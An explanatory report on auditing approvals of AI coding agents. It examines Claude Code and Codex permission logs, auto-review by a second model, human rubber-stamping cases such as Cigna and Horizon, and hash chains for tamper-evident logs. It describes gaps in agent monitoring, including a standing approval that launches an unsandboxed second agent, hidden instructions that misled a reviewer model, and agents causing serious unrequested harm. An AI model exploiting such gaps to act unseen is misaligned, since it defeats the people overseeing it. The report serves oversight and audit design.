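A second event, `permission_mode_changed`, records the old mode, the new mode and the trigger. The trigger may be a keyboard shortcut, leaving plan mode, opting in to auto mode, or a check that denied auto mode. The trigger field is blank if the change came through a bridge or through the software development kit (SDK) that other programs use to run Claude Code, so an auditor might mistake the blank for missing data.

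The `tool_decision` event has no field for the permission mode, and neither do the standard fields that Claude Code adds to every event. An auditor has to work out the mode from the logged mode changes, and may get it wrong if one of those entries is lost.

### The many meanings of "config"

An accepted call with the source `config` may have gone ahead because of:

- the project's settings;
- a rule in the user's personal settings;
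- a policy that the company's administrators manage;
- an option that someone set when launching the program;
- the active permission mode;
- an approval earlier in the same interactive session;
- the tool itself, if Claude Code treats it as inherently safe.

Anthropic states that the event does not indicate which of these applied: a personal rule, company policy, the shared project's settings, or Anthropic's own decision that the tool is inherently safe. This makes it hard to hold anyone accountable, because the developer is responsible for a personal rule, the administrators for company policy, and whoever last edited the shared project for its settings.

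Claude Code also logs the source as `config` when a program that should pass the agent's question to a user returns an invalid answer, or when the input connection closes while the question is waiting. A rejection with this source may therefore come from a rule that forbids the call or from a software fault.

Before version 2.1.216, Claude Code recorded these failures as `user_reject`. A company that compared the months before and after the upgrade might see recorded refusals fall because of the label change and wrongly conclude that its staff had become less careful. The auditor needs the version number to interpret the source. The export includes it for terminal sessions, but for coding sessions in Anthropic's desktop app the same field contains the app's version.

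The label can also distort summary figures. Anthropic describes Claude Code's counter of accepted and rejected file edits as counting the user's decisions, but it can also include decisions whose source is `config` or `hook`. A manager who wants to know how often people accept the agent's edits has to filter out those two sources first.

### Five tool calls

Suppose a developer at the wholesaler opens an interactive session and asks Claude Code to fix the payment agent's duplicate-invoice check. The log contains five decisions. `Bash` is the tool that runs commands.

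| Call | Time | Tool | Decision | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:00:05 | Read | accept | `config` |
| 2 | 14:01:10 | Edit | accept | `user_temporary` |
| 3 | 14:02:30 | Edit | accept | `config` |
| 4 | 14:04:00 | Bash | accept | `config` |
| 5 | 14:05:20 | Bash | reject | `user_abort` |

Only call 2 has a person's acceptance. Someone was asked about that edit and allowed it, so it was under per-decision approval. The auditor can't tell whether the answer covered only that edit or all later edits too.

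If it covered them all, that would explain why Claude Code did not prompt for approval of call 3. But a project setting, a personal rule or a permissive mode would leave the same log entry. It is just as unclear what allowed call 1, although reading a file is less worrying.

Call 4 matters most because it runs a command, which can do almost anything the developer's account can. The log shows that the software accepted the call without an answer from the developer. It doesn't show why, and by default it doesn't include the command.

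Call 5 did not run because the developer dismissed the question. The developer may have thought the command looked dangerous or may have wanted to type a new instruction, so an auditor should not count the dismissal as a considered refusal.

Now add the two changes of mode from the same session:

| Time | From | To | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10 | `default` | `bypassPermissions` | `shift_tab` |
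| 14:04:40 | `bypassPermissions` | `default` | `shift_tab` |

If no earlier change is missing, the first entry shows that the session was in `default` mode until 14:03:10, so a permissive mode can't explain call 3. The developer's answer to call 2 is then the most likely explanation, though a saved rule or a project setting is also possible.

Call 4 ran while `bypassPermissions` was on, which was enough to allow it, though an allow rule might have permitted it anyway. The auditor can now ask the developer why they turned off permission prompts for 90 seconds.

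Neither event shows whether anyone was watching call 4. The trigger `shift_tab` is a keyboard shortcut, so somebody was probably at the keyboard 50 seconds before the call and 40 seconds after it, but they may or may not have been reading the agent's output. Claude Code also measures the time a user spends on keyboard activity, but by default it exports this figure only once a minute, and a developer who is watching closely may not touch a key. The auditor can rule out per-decision approval for call 4, but can't tell whether the agent was supervised or unattended.

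### Joining the events correctly

The auditor should combine the tables by matching the session ID and sorting by time. Each event also has a sequence number, but the count restarts whenever the program restarts, so if the developer closes the program and later resumes the session, a new event can have a lower number than an old one. Anthropic recommends using the number only to order events with the same timestamp.

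The call's ID links each decision to a separate `tool_result` event, which Claude Code writes after the tool runs. Calls 1 to 4 should each have one, but not call 5, which never ran. A result without a matching decision suggests that part of the log is missing, so a company should run a short test in every kind of session it uses and check that the two events match.

A join can't recover a mode that the software never logged. If a developer starts a session in `bypassPermissions` and stays there, the software logs no `permission_mode_changed` event. The log would contain a series of `config` decisions that could equally have come from a cautious mode with many allow rules.

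Companies can partly fix this themselves. Claude Code lets them add their own fields to every event, so the script that launches it could record the starting mode. That value would be out of date as soon as someone switched modes, but an auditor could start from it and follow the logged mode changes.

If the developer has signed in with a Claude account, every event includes their email address, even when the source is `config`. The address identifies whose session it was, but does not mean that this person approved the call. If Claude Code connects with a direct API key or through a cloud provider such as Amazon Bedrock, the events contain only a session ID and a random installation ID, unless the company adds the user's identity.

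### When nobody is at the terminal

Another program can run Claude Code without an interactive terminal, for example in a nightly job. In these *non-interactive* sessions, some of the same labels have different meanings.

| What happened | Interactive session | Non-interactive session |
|---|---|---|
| The user accepts once | `user_temporary` | `user_temporary` |
| An earlier approval for the session covers a later call | `config` | `user_temporary` |
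| The user accepts and saves a rule | `user_permanent` | `user_permanent` |
| The saved rule covers a later call | `config` | `user_permanent` |
| The user answers "No" | `user_reject` | `user_reject` |
| A personal rule blocks a later call | `config` | `user_reject` |

In interactive sessions, the log doesn't show whether a `config` decision rests on a person's earlier answer. In non-interactive sessions, an automatic match with a saved rule looks like a new answer from a person. Suppose a developer saved a rule in January and a nightly job makes 200 matching calls one night in June. The log for that night will contain 200 acceptances marked `user_permanent`, though the developer reviewed none of those calls.

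An auditor who counts every source beginning with `user_` as a human approval would badly overcount human approvals. The most direct clue to whether a human was involved is the `app.entrypoint` field, which records how someone launched the session and distinguishes the ordinary terminal program from the SDK versions. Claude Code leaves this field out by default, so companies that run both kinds of session should turn it on.

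### What is off by default

Claude Code exports nothing to a company's monitoring system until someone turns on exporting. Even then, the events leave out the text of the user's requests, the model's replies and the details of each tool call. For call 4, the log would record that a command ran but not which one. For external tools the user has connected, it would contain only the generic name `mcp_tool`.

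Leaving tool details out of the logs protects passwords and private data, but a company that needs an audit trail should enable them, restrict who can read them, and remove secrets before storing them.

When the logs include the details, the auditor can also compare the decision event with the result event. The two may contain different versions of a command, because the permission step can rewrite it before it runs. In that case, the user may have accepted something other than what Claude Code executed.

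Developers can turn off the event log in their own settings unless administrators lock that setting. The full transcript on the developer's computer is only a temporary substitute, because Claude Code normally deletes transcripts after 30 days.

Claude Code can also export *traces*, a beta feature that records how long each step took. One entry measures how long a tool call waited for a permission decision. Others give the IDs of a subordinate agent and the agent that started it, a link that many logs lack. An auditor can use the tool call's ID to match these agent IDs to a decision.

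Cowork, another Anthropic agent, runs in the company's desktop app and has a simpler log. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page for Cowork lists the same six sources, but no event for a change of mode and no ID for matching a decision to its result. The result does repeat the source. The export starts only after an administrator enters an address for it, and it leaves out sessions already open.

Cowork's events list its terminal as "non-interactive". If its labels follow Claude Code's rules for such sessions, a later automatic match would look like a person's answer in the log. The Cowork page doesn't define the labels, so a company should test this before relying on them.

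### How Codex separates approval from the sandbox

Codex has two main settings. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the *sandbox mode* determines what the agent can technically do, and the *approval policy* determines when it must ask for approval. A third setting determines who reviews the requests. The table gives some common combinations.

| Sandbox mode | Approval policy | Reviewer | What happens |
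|---|---|---|---|
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | User | Codex edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking, and asks a person before going outside it or using the network |
| `workspace-write` | `on-request` | Another model | The same limits apply, but a model answers most of the requests |
| `read-only` | `never` | None | Codex can only read files and never asks |
| `danger-full-access` | `never` | None | Codex has no sandbox and never asks |

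The last two rows show why the approval policy can't serve as an oversight mode. Both have the policy `never`, but one agent can only read files, while the other can delete them or send them elsewhere. Even under `on-request`, a call that stays in the sandbox runs without approval, so the policy alone doesn't show which oversight mode applied to each call.

In the developer's session, Codex could have made calls 1 to 4 without asking, if the command in call 4 stayed inside the sandbox. It would have asked about call 5 if that command needed the network. The log would then record one request for a person's approval, but not whether the developer watched the other four calls.

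Codex's `tool_decision` event records whether a call was approved or denied, and whether the decision came from the configuration or the user. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* also describes a counter of approval requests, with separate outcomes for a single approval, an approval for the rest of the session, an approval with an amendment, a denial and an abort. Codex's wording distinguishes the first two more clearly than Claude Code's does.

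"Configuration" can still cover very broad permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff who used Codex had allowed every command beginning with `python`. Such a command can run almost any program. One configuration file gave standing approval to `codex exec --yolo`, which starts a second agent that runs without a sandbox and without asking for approval. The first agent's log could record an ordinary approved command while the second agent worked without restrictions.

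Codex's export is off by default and hides the text of users' requests unless someone chooses to include it. Codex's sandbox also normally blocks network access, and OpenAI warns that the export then can't reach the company's monitoring system. A company must turn on the export and allow it network access.

### Whether Codex records a change of policy

According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex records the sandbox and approval settings in `codex.conversation_starts`, an event at the beginning of a session. Codex emits this event once per session, according to *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on an independent blog. But users can change their permissions with a command partway through a session.

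OpenAI's lists of representative Codex events include no equivalent of Claude Code's `permission_mode_changed`. Suppose a Codex session starts under `on-request` at 09:00, and the developer switches to full access at 11:00. At 11:05, Codex sends a file to an outside server without asking. An auditor who relies on the session's opening event will think Codex should have asked, and may look for a software fault or a missing approval.

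The documentation is not entirely consistent about which events record the sandbox and approval settings. *Advanced Configuration* also lists them in a general description of event metadata, which could mean that every event has them. The code suggests otherwise. In the example in OpenAI's *codex-otel*, the part of Codex that produces this log, the shared information includes the session, model, account and terminal type, but not the approval policy. Vaughan's list of common fields omits it too.

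Codex probably logs the policy only at the start of each session and does not log later changes. OpenAI advises companies to review events periodically for changes to approval and sandbox settings. If so, that review would show when a developer started a session with looser settings than the previous one, but not when a developer loosened them during a session. A company can check its own version by changing the policy during a test session and seeing which events are logged.

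Some users draw conclusions that these logs don't support. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*, writes that a company can prove that no command ran in production without a matching rule or "an explicit human click". The proof would fail if "configuration" referred to a policy of never asking for approval, or if some sessions exported nothing. The post also recommends keeping a 10% sample for routine monitoring. If approval events were sampled too, the company could not prove anything about the 90% it discarded.

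### When another model approves

In April 2026 OpenAI released auto-review, which sends Codex's approval requests to a second agent. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the main agent requests approval when it needs to act outside its sandbox. The second agent receives the exact request and a shortened transcript of the conversation, without the main agent's hidden reasoning. It approves or denies the request and gives its reasons. After a denial, the main agent must find a safer approach or ask the user.

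No person accepts these actions, so they are supervised or unattended, however careful the reviewing model may be.

Codex labels approvals by source, using `user` for people, `config` for settings and `automated_reviewer` for the model. A code change on 19 March 2026, before the public release, added the model's label. OpenAI's main documentation still mentions only configuration and user, so an auditor who built a report from it might omit the model's approvals or misclassify them.

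The numbers involved could be large. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| The reviewing model approved | 713 |
| The model denied, and Codex found a safer way | 4 |
| The model denied, and Codex stopped to ask the user | 3 |

People received three approval requests here, instead of the 720 they would have received with manual approval, and the log would contain 713 approvals that no person gave. OpenAI reports that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often overall, but that the ratios depend on the task and the sandbox.

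An approval rate of 99% doesn't show how well the reviewer works, since most requests may be harmless. OpenAI also tested the reviewer on artificial cases that it should deny. It caught 99.3% of the cases in which hidden instructions directed the agent to steal data or run hostile code, and 90.3% of those in which an overeager agent was about to transfer data, weaken security or do something irreversible. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and its testers also found ways to mislead the reviewer.

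An investigator would need to know which reviewer approved a harmful action. At the time of the tests, auto-review used GPT-5.4 Thinking with a low level of reasoning, and OpenAI found that stronger models did better. Companies can also rewrite part of the reviewer's policy. The record should therefore include the reviewer's model and policy version, as it would for the main agent. OpenAI's representative list of events includes neither, though the review transcripts, which Codex keeps on the user's computer by default, may help.

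A user can respond to a denial by picking the denied action from a list and approving one retry. The request then goes back to the reviewing model with the user's approval, but the model may deny it again if its policy doesn't allow an override. If the action runs, both the user and the model have approved it, and a single source field in the log can name only one of them.

Reviews that time out need their own label as well. When a review times out, the action does not run, and OpenAI tells the main agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove the action unsafe. The Codex app displays "Timed out" separately from "Denied", but the counter of approval requests has no outcome for timeouts. A company that uses this counter to measure how strict the reviewer is should first find out whether and how it counts them.

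After a security alert at OpenAI, an AI agent examines the logs of the user's original request, the tool calls and the approval decisions, and passes its analysis to the security team (OpenAI, 2026). One model can therefore propose an action, another approve it and a third help to judge it afterwards. The third model would need the source label to detect that no person had approved the action.

### No common label for the mode

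OpenTelemetry publishes shared names for common fields so that one monitoring system can read logs from several products. Anthropic marks which fields in Claude Code's traces follow OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI. The marked fields include the model, the response ID, the reason the response ended and the tool call ID. Anthropic does not mark the decision, its source or the permission modes.

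This suggests that the approval fields are Anthropic's own, though the conventions may still contain an equivalent. For similar decisions, Claude Code logs "accept" and "reject", while Codex logs "approved" and "denied". Sending both logs through OpenTelemetry puts them in one place but doesn't give their labels the same meaning.

A company that uses both agents has to translate their approval labels into its own, and some labels have no exact match. Claude Code's `user_temporary` could correspond to Codex's single approval or its approval for the session. The company should record each vendor's original label and the product's version alongside the translated label, so that an auditor can correct the translation later.

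## Does a record of human approval show that a human decided?

Suppose the wholesaler's record names a clerk as the approver of the second Halden payment. A reader may take that entry to mean that she pressed the button, examined the payment, or could have stopped it. Each of these can be false while the others are true. The clerk might have clicked without looking, or studied the invoice on a screen that had no "Reject" button. Or a colleague might have clicked in her open session while she was at lunch.

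The entry is direct evidence only of a click under the clerk's name.

### Whose click was it?

Horizon is the accounting system that the Post Office installed in its UK branches. Subpostmasters ran branches under contract. The Post Office held them responsible for shortfalls in their accounts and prosecuted many of them, so it mattered a great deal whether anyone else could change those accounts.

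In *Bates & others -v- Post Office*, the High Court judge, Fraser (2019), found that Fujitsu, which supplied the Post Office's Horizon system, could insert, edit and delete a branch's transaction data without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Richard Roll, who had worked for Fujitsu, gave evidence that he had changed branch data without the subpostmasters' knowledge. Fujitsu's witnesses first said that this was impossible, then accepted before the trial that it was possible. A Fujitsu witness confirmed that an inserted transaction would look like the subpostmaster's own.

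Fujitsu's records could not correct this false attribution. The company kept no logs of its most powerful users before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs showed only when those users logged on and off. Both sides' experts agreed that even the later logs were not useful evidence of remote access. One expert established that staff had used a particularly powerful role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, but there was very little detail about why.

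A separate audit store held a record of the keys that someone had actually pressed in a branch. The Post Office had to request this record from Fujitsu, which charged for such requests. Fujitsu therefore held the best evidence of who had made an entry, even though its own staff might have made it.

Fraser found that remote access had affected branch accounts in some instances, but the trial did not establish how many of the shortfalls were caused by remote access. Bugs in Horizon could also cause shortfalls.

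Horizon recorded transactions rather than approvals, but an approval log can fail in the same way. If an administrator can write "approved by clerk 14" into the wholesaler's database, the clerk's name shows only that someone with access entered it. The record should therefore include both the person named as the approver and the account that wrote the entry.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

In many US states, a doctor must review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on how the insurer Cigna handled these reviews for some low-cost tests and treatments. A system called PxDx compared each bill with a list of diagnoses Cigna would pay for. If the diagnosis was not on the list, the claim went to a company doctor, who signed the denial.

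Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours for all the doctors combined. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in January and February, which would take about 40 hours at that average. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that clearing 50 claims took ten seconds.

Cigna rejects this account. It said publicly that it automatically pays 94% of the claims in this process and that its medical directors review those where the codes don't match. The directors receive at most 50 claims at a time for individual review, according to *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’*, from Becker's, a trade publication. In a court filing, *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its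 doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

Part of the disagreement is about what a reviewer has to examine. If the software has already found that a diagnosis is not on the list, a doctor might be able to confirm this in a second or two, but nobody could decide that quickly whether a particular patient needed a particular test.

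A record can show that a human approved a decision without showing that a human made it. Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. But the test had revealed one, and Cigna paid after an independent reviewer found the test medically necessary. To make an approval meaningful, a company should specify in advance what the approver must check.

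The average also hides how the doctors divided their time. A doctor who spends a minute on a batch of 50 claims averages 1.2 seconds per claim, but may have spent 50 seconds on one unusual claim and hardly looked at the others. Recording one approval covering 50 claims would be more accurate than recording 50 approvals of 1.2 seconds each.

Whoever edited the list may have had more influence than the doctors. In 2014 Cigna considered adding to the list a test for nerve damage, which it had been paying for without review. Cigna officials estimated that the change would lead the company to deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and Cigna added the test. A doctor would sign each of these denials, but an investigator should also find out who changed the list.

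Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. That July, Cigna (2023) said its PxDx software involved neither artificial intelligence nor an algorithm. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) again denied that PxDx was an "algorithm", but admitted using the process to determine whether certain services were medically necessary.

In March 2025 the court dismissed one of the three claims and half of the named plaintiffs. It let the remaining plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to members of employer health plans and violated California's unfair competition law. By August 2026 only two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

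On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million people (Hoff, 2026, *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit*). The two sides proposed filing arguments on this question until March 2027, so it may be a long time before a court rules on how long the doctors spent or whether that was enough.

### Could the reviewer have refused?

A logged acceptance is not evidence that anyone agreed if the screen offered no way to refuse. Horizon had no button for disputing a shortfall, so a subpostmaster who thought a figure was wrong could not record that in the system. A Fujitsu witness said that leaving the button out was a deliberate design choice.

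An approver may also have a "Reject" button but good reason not to use it. naviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, used software to predict how many days of care a patient would need after leaving hospital. Its internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the software's projection, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. The newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered, which campaigns against such practices, reports this in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. For a projected stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours. Employees under that target could hardly use their own judgement, even if every record showed that a person had set the discharge date.

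The best evidence that a reviewer could have refused is that reviewers in the same job did refuse, their refusals took effect, and they suffered no penalty. If there are no refusals to examine, a company can stage one. The wholesaler could ask a clerk to reject a dummy payment and then check that no money left the account. This would test whether a rejection stops a payment, but not whether the clerk's manager would support her if she rejected a real payment to an important supplier.

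### How carefully do people review AI agents' actions?

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions too readily. It is a particular risk with AI agents because a user may have to answer dozens of permission prompts in one session.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. An undated earlier post, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

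As with OpenAI's reviewing model, a high approval rate alone doesn't show how good the review is, since most requests may be harmless. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely than commands. However, a user may reject a reasonable plan to change one detail, so the rates for plans and commands don't measure quite the same thing.

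Measuring the quality of review requires knowing which requests people should refuse. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research vendor. The testers used Claude Code in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At one point in each session, the prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command never ran, whatever the tester answered.

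Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to the classifier behind *auto mode*, in which a model reviews actions in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the total to 943.

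I'd be cautious about these results because the testers had none of their own code at risk, and developers working on their own company's systems might be more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that automatic review works. It doesn't say whether it randomised when the dangerous command appeared, so the drop from 17% to 5% could partly reflect differences between the testers who saw it early and those who saw it late.

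The experiment also can't show how much of the failure was due to automation bias, because Anthropic had no comparison group that judged the same commands without an agent proposing them. A tester who didn't understand the command might have approved it no matter who suggested it.

Still, the strength of an approval as evidence depends heavily on the catch rate. Suppose that 100 of the wholesaler's next 10,000 payments are duplicates, and that the clerk never rejects a good payment. If she catches duplicates at the testers' rate, she will stop about 14 and approve 86. A payment she approves then has a 0.86% chance of being a duplicate, down from 1% before her review. If she catches 89, the chance falls to 0.11%. The log would show "approved" in both cases.

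Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. "Serious" here means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because a model graded the sessions and people may choose different modes for different kinds of work.

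Many users have stopped reviewing individual commands. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing approval for shell commands, and many of these approvals were broad enough to cover almost any program. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in `bypassPermissions`, and the event log does not record a session's starting mode if the user never switches.

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session. The prompts that still reach people are therefore likely to be riskier than before, so a fall in a company's approval rate after August would not by itself show that its developers had become more careful.

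### What extra fields can show

Suppose the wholesaler adds five fields to each approval. For invoice 7731-B, they show that the clerk took nine seconds, opened the invoice but not Halden's payment history, and changed nothing. She had rejected 1 of the last 500 requests she reviewed, and this was her 70th in 90 minutes.

**Time spent.** As with gaps between timestamps, a short review time can rule out some kinds of checking, but a long one proves little. An adult reads roughly four words a second, so nobody can read a ten-page contract in nine seconds. Nine seconds may be enough, though, for an experienced clerk to check a familiar supplier, an amount and an account number.

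If the wholesaler investigates every approval that takes less than ten seconds, clerks will soon learn to wait eleven seconds before approving. An auditor might notice an unusual number of approvals just above the limit, but the times would no longer show how long anyone had spent reading.

**Material opened.** This field is more useful for the Halden payment because the earlier payment appeared only in the history. If the clerk's screen didn't display that history and she didn't open it, she could not have found the duplicate there. Even if she had opened it, the log couldn't show whether she read it. Once clerks know that managers check this field, they may open every document and close it again. The company should identify the one or two documents that matter for each type of decision and put them on the approval screen.

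**Changes made.** A clerk who corrects the amount of a payment has clearly looked at the amount, but she may not have looked at the account number. A clerk who changes nothing may still have checked the payment, since a correct payment needs no changes. If managers reward changes, clerks can make trivial ones, such as rewording the payment reference, so the wholesaler should count only changes to the payee, account, amount or date.

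In supervised operation, an interruption suggests that the user was watching at that moment, but a log without interruptions doesn't show whether anyone was watching. Digital Watch reports that the longest uninterrupted runs of Claude Code now exceed 40 minutes.

**Rejection rate.** One rejection in 500 is alarming if 1% of payments are duplicates, because the clerk should have rejected about five. It is reasonable if an automatic check removes almost all the bad payments before she sees them. The rate also doesn't show whether she rejected the right ones. A clerk who rejected five good payments would have the expected rate without catching a bad payment, and a rejection quota would encourage this.

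**Workload.** Seventy requests in 90 minutes is one every 77 seconds, including any time the clerk spent on other work. Anthropic's experiment suggests that both the pace and the number of earlier requests matter. Workload is weak evidence of whether a person examined a given payment, but it is hard for a clerk to manipulate and often reflects a decision by her manager. Managers can manipulate it, for example by dividing one person's approvals between two names.

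Clerks and managers will also adapt to measures that are not formal targets. Every month, Cigna's medical directors received a scorecard showing how quickly they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna says its doctors have no incentive to deny claims, but a doctor who receives such a scorecard may conclude that the company values speed.

### Testing reviewers with known mistakes

A company can measure review quality more directly by copying the design of Anthropic's experiment. The wholesaler could add one fake duplicate to every hundred payment requests and record how many the clerk catches. If she handles 480 requests a day, she will see about 100 fakes in a month. If she catches 80 of them, the margin of error is about eight percentage points, small enough to distinguish her from someone who catches 14.

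The fake payments must look real, or clerks will learn to recognise them. The software must also block them whatever the clerk answers, and mark them so auditors can exclude them from the ordinary figures. This method measures how well a clerk reviews over a month, but it can't show whether she examined invoice 7731-B on 14 May.

Appeals also provide evidence, but it is incomplete. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that around 80% of the initial denials that Cigna customers appealed were overturned, but doesn't make clear whether this figure is for PxDx alone. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal after a PxDx review.

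If both figures applied to the same 1,000 denials, there would be 50 appeals, and 40 would succeed. The true error rate could be well above 4%, because many people pay a small bill rather than appeal. It is probably below 80%, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. An appeal may also succeed because the patient supplied new information, not because the first reviewer was careless.

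A better method is to give a random sample of all the decisions, including uncontested ones, to a second reviewer who can't see the first answer. This takes more work than counting appeals, but it can uncover mistakes that the people affected never noticed.

### The case against monitoring reviewers

Detailed records of review also contain personal information about the reviewers. A log of every document a clerk opened and every pause she took could reveal when she was unwell or how often she took a break. It could also disadvantage someone who works more slowly because of a disability. These are good reasons not to use webcams or eye trackers, especially as neither can show whether a person understood what was on the screen.

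The objection is weaker for workload and rejection rates, because the wholesaler can calculate both from the names, answers and timestamps it already needs for the approval log. Only the time on screen and the documents opened require new monitoring. The wholesaler could keep those details for a shorter period, show managers only team averages (though these hide very little in a team of two clerks), and release one person's data only for a specific investigation.

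A second objection is that monitoring moves the blame onto junior staff. The clerk's name is on the approval, so a record that she spent nine seconds on it gives the company a convenient explanation for the lost €48,200. The people who chose her workload and designed her screen may not appear in the log.

The Cigna case gives this some support. ProPublica named three doctors and published the number of claims each had denied. It also reported that Alan Muney, a senior executive, and his team had created the system the doctors used, and that, according to a former official, Cigna's lawyers had approved the idea. An investigator who had only the signatures would have found just the doctors.

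However, recording less does not necessarily make the clerk safer. If the record contains only the word "approved", her employer can claim that she had every opportunity to check the payment and did not. A fuller record would show that this was her 70th request in 90 minutes and that the screen left out the payment history. Both facts would help her defence.

A reviewer's records would help her only if she could obtain them. Subpostmasters using the Post Office's Horizon system could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60, and could not investigate many of the system's faults from the data they had. Reviewers should therefore have access to their own records for as long as the company can use those records against them. The log should also name whoever set the reviewers' workload, targets and screen layout.

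Test results need similar limits. A clerk who misses most of the fake duplicates while her colleagues catch them may need training. If all the clerks miss most of them, disciplining any one of them would be unfair and would probably achieve little. The wholesaler should instead stop treating their approval as a safeguard and improve the automatic duplicate check.

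## How can missing or altered records be detected?

Suppose an auditor looks for the record of the second Halden payment, which the wholesaler's agent made while unattended. The record could have failed in four ways.

| Failure | Example | What the auditor finds |
|---|---|---|
| Never written | Someone had switched logging off before the agent paid | No record |
| Deleted | An administrator removed the record the next day | No record |
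| Altered | An administrator changed "unattended" to "supervised" the next day | A record with the wrong mode |
| False when written | The supervisor went to lunch without changing the setting, so the software wrote "supervised" | A record with the wrong mode |

A reader of an ordinary log can't tell whether a missing record was deleted or never written, or whether a wrong mode was altered later or recorded wrongly by the software. Cryptography can expose deletion and alteration, but it does little to detect records that the software never wrote or wrote falsely.

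### Hash chains

In a *hash chain*, each hash covers the new record and the previous hash:

`h(n) = H( h(n−1) ‖ r(n) )`

Here `r(n)` is the new record, `H` is the hash function, and `‖` joins two pieces of data end to end. The first record uses a fixed starting value in place of a previous hash. *Soei* (Khan and Kumar K S, 2026) uses this formula in a prototype that records the work of coding agents.

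The table shows four of the wholesaler's payments, with invented hashes shortened to four characters. The administrator has changed the mode in record 2.

| Record | Time | Mode | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:01:56 | Unattended | 8c1f | 8c1f |
| 2 (Halden) | 10:02:11 | Unattended, altered to supervised | 41d0 | e97a |
| 3 | 10:02:26 | Unattended | b652 | 03cd |
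| 4 | 10:02:41 | Unattended | 7fe8 | d514 |

If the administrator changes only the mode in record 2, the auditor will calculate e97a for that record but find 41d0 in the log. If the administrator also replaces 41d0 with e97a, record 3's hash will no longer match, because it depends on record 2's. Deleting record 2 also causes a mismatch at record 3.

A broken chain isn't proof of tampering. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which proposes a log format for AI agents, notes that a crash or storage fault can also break a chain. A broken chain also doesn't reveal what the original record contained, so the wholesaler needs a second copy of the log to recover the original oversight mode.

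### Lodging a hash with an outsider

An administrator who controls the whole log can alter record 2 and then recalculate every later hash, so that the new chain is consistent. Khan and Kumar K S's prototype checks about 126,000 records a second, and recalculating a hash is much the same work. At that speed, the administrator could rebuild a year of the wholesaler's records, about 2.1 million, in 17 seconds.

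Signing each record doesn't help if the administrator also has the signing key. According to Sharif, hashing and signing together take about two milliseconds a record, so forging the signatures for the whole year would take about 70 minutes.

The wholesaler can prevent this by regularly sending the latest hash to someone outside the company, such as its auditor. If the auditor received 7fe8 after the fourth payment, the altered chain won't match, because it now ends in d514. The auditor learns nothing about the payments from the hash. The auditor must keep every hash it receives. Otherwise, an administrator could rebuild the chain and wait for the next hash to replace the old one.

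This protects a record only once the auditor has a hash that covers it. If the wholesaler sends a hash each midnight, someone could alter the 10:02 record at 15:00 that day without being detected. The wholesaler could instead use a *timestamp authority*, a service that signs a hash together with the time. Sharif estimates that a request takes 50 to 200 milliseconds, so the wholesaler could timestamp every payment. A faster system would have to send hashes in batches.

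Outside copies also help detect records deleted from the end of the chain. If an administrator deletes the last 20 records, the remaining chain is still valid, but it no longer includes the hash that the auditor holds.

Sharif's format also needs outside copies because an administrator can delete a whole session (one bounded run of an agent) without breaking any other session's chain. Sharif recommends storing a hash of each completed session in a separate system. But an agent that pays suppliers continuously may run for weeks before its session ends, so the wholesaler should also store hashes there during the session.

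### Merkle trees

To check one record against the latest hash in a chain, an auditor needs every later record. This is slow for a long log, and it reveals payments unrelated to the dispute.

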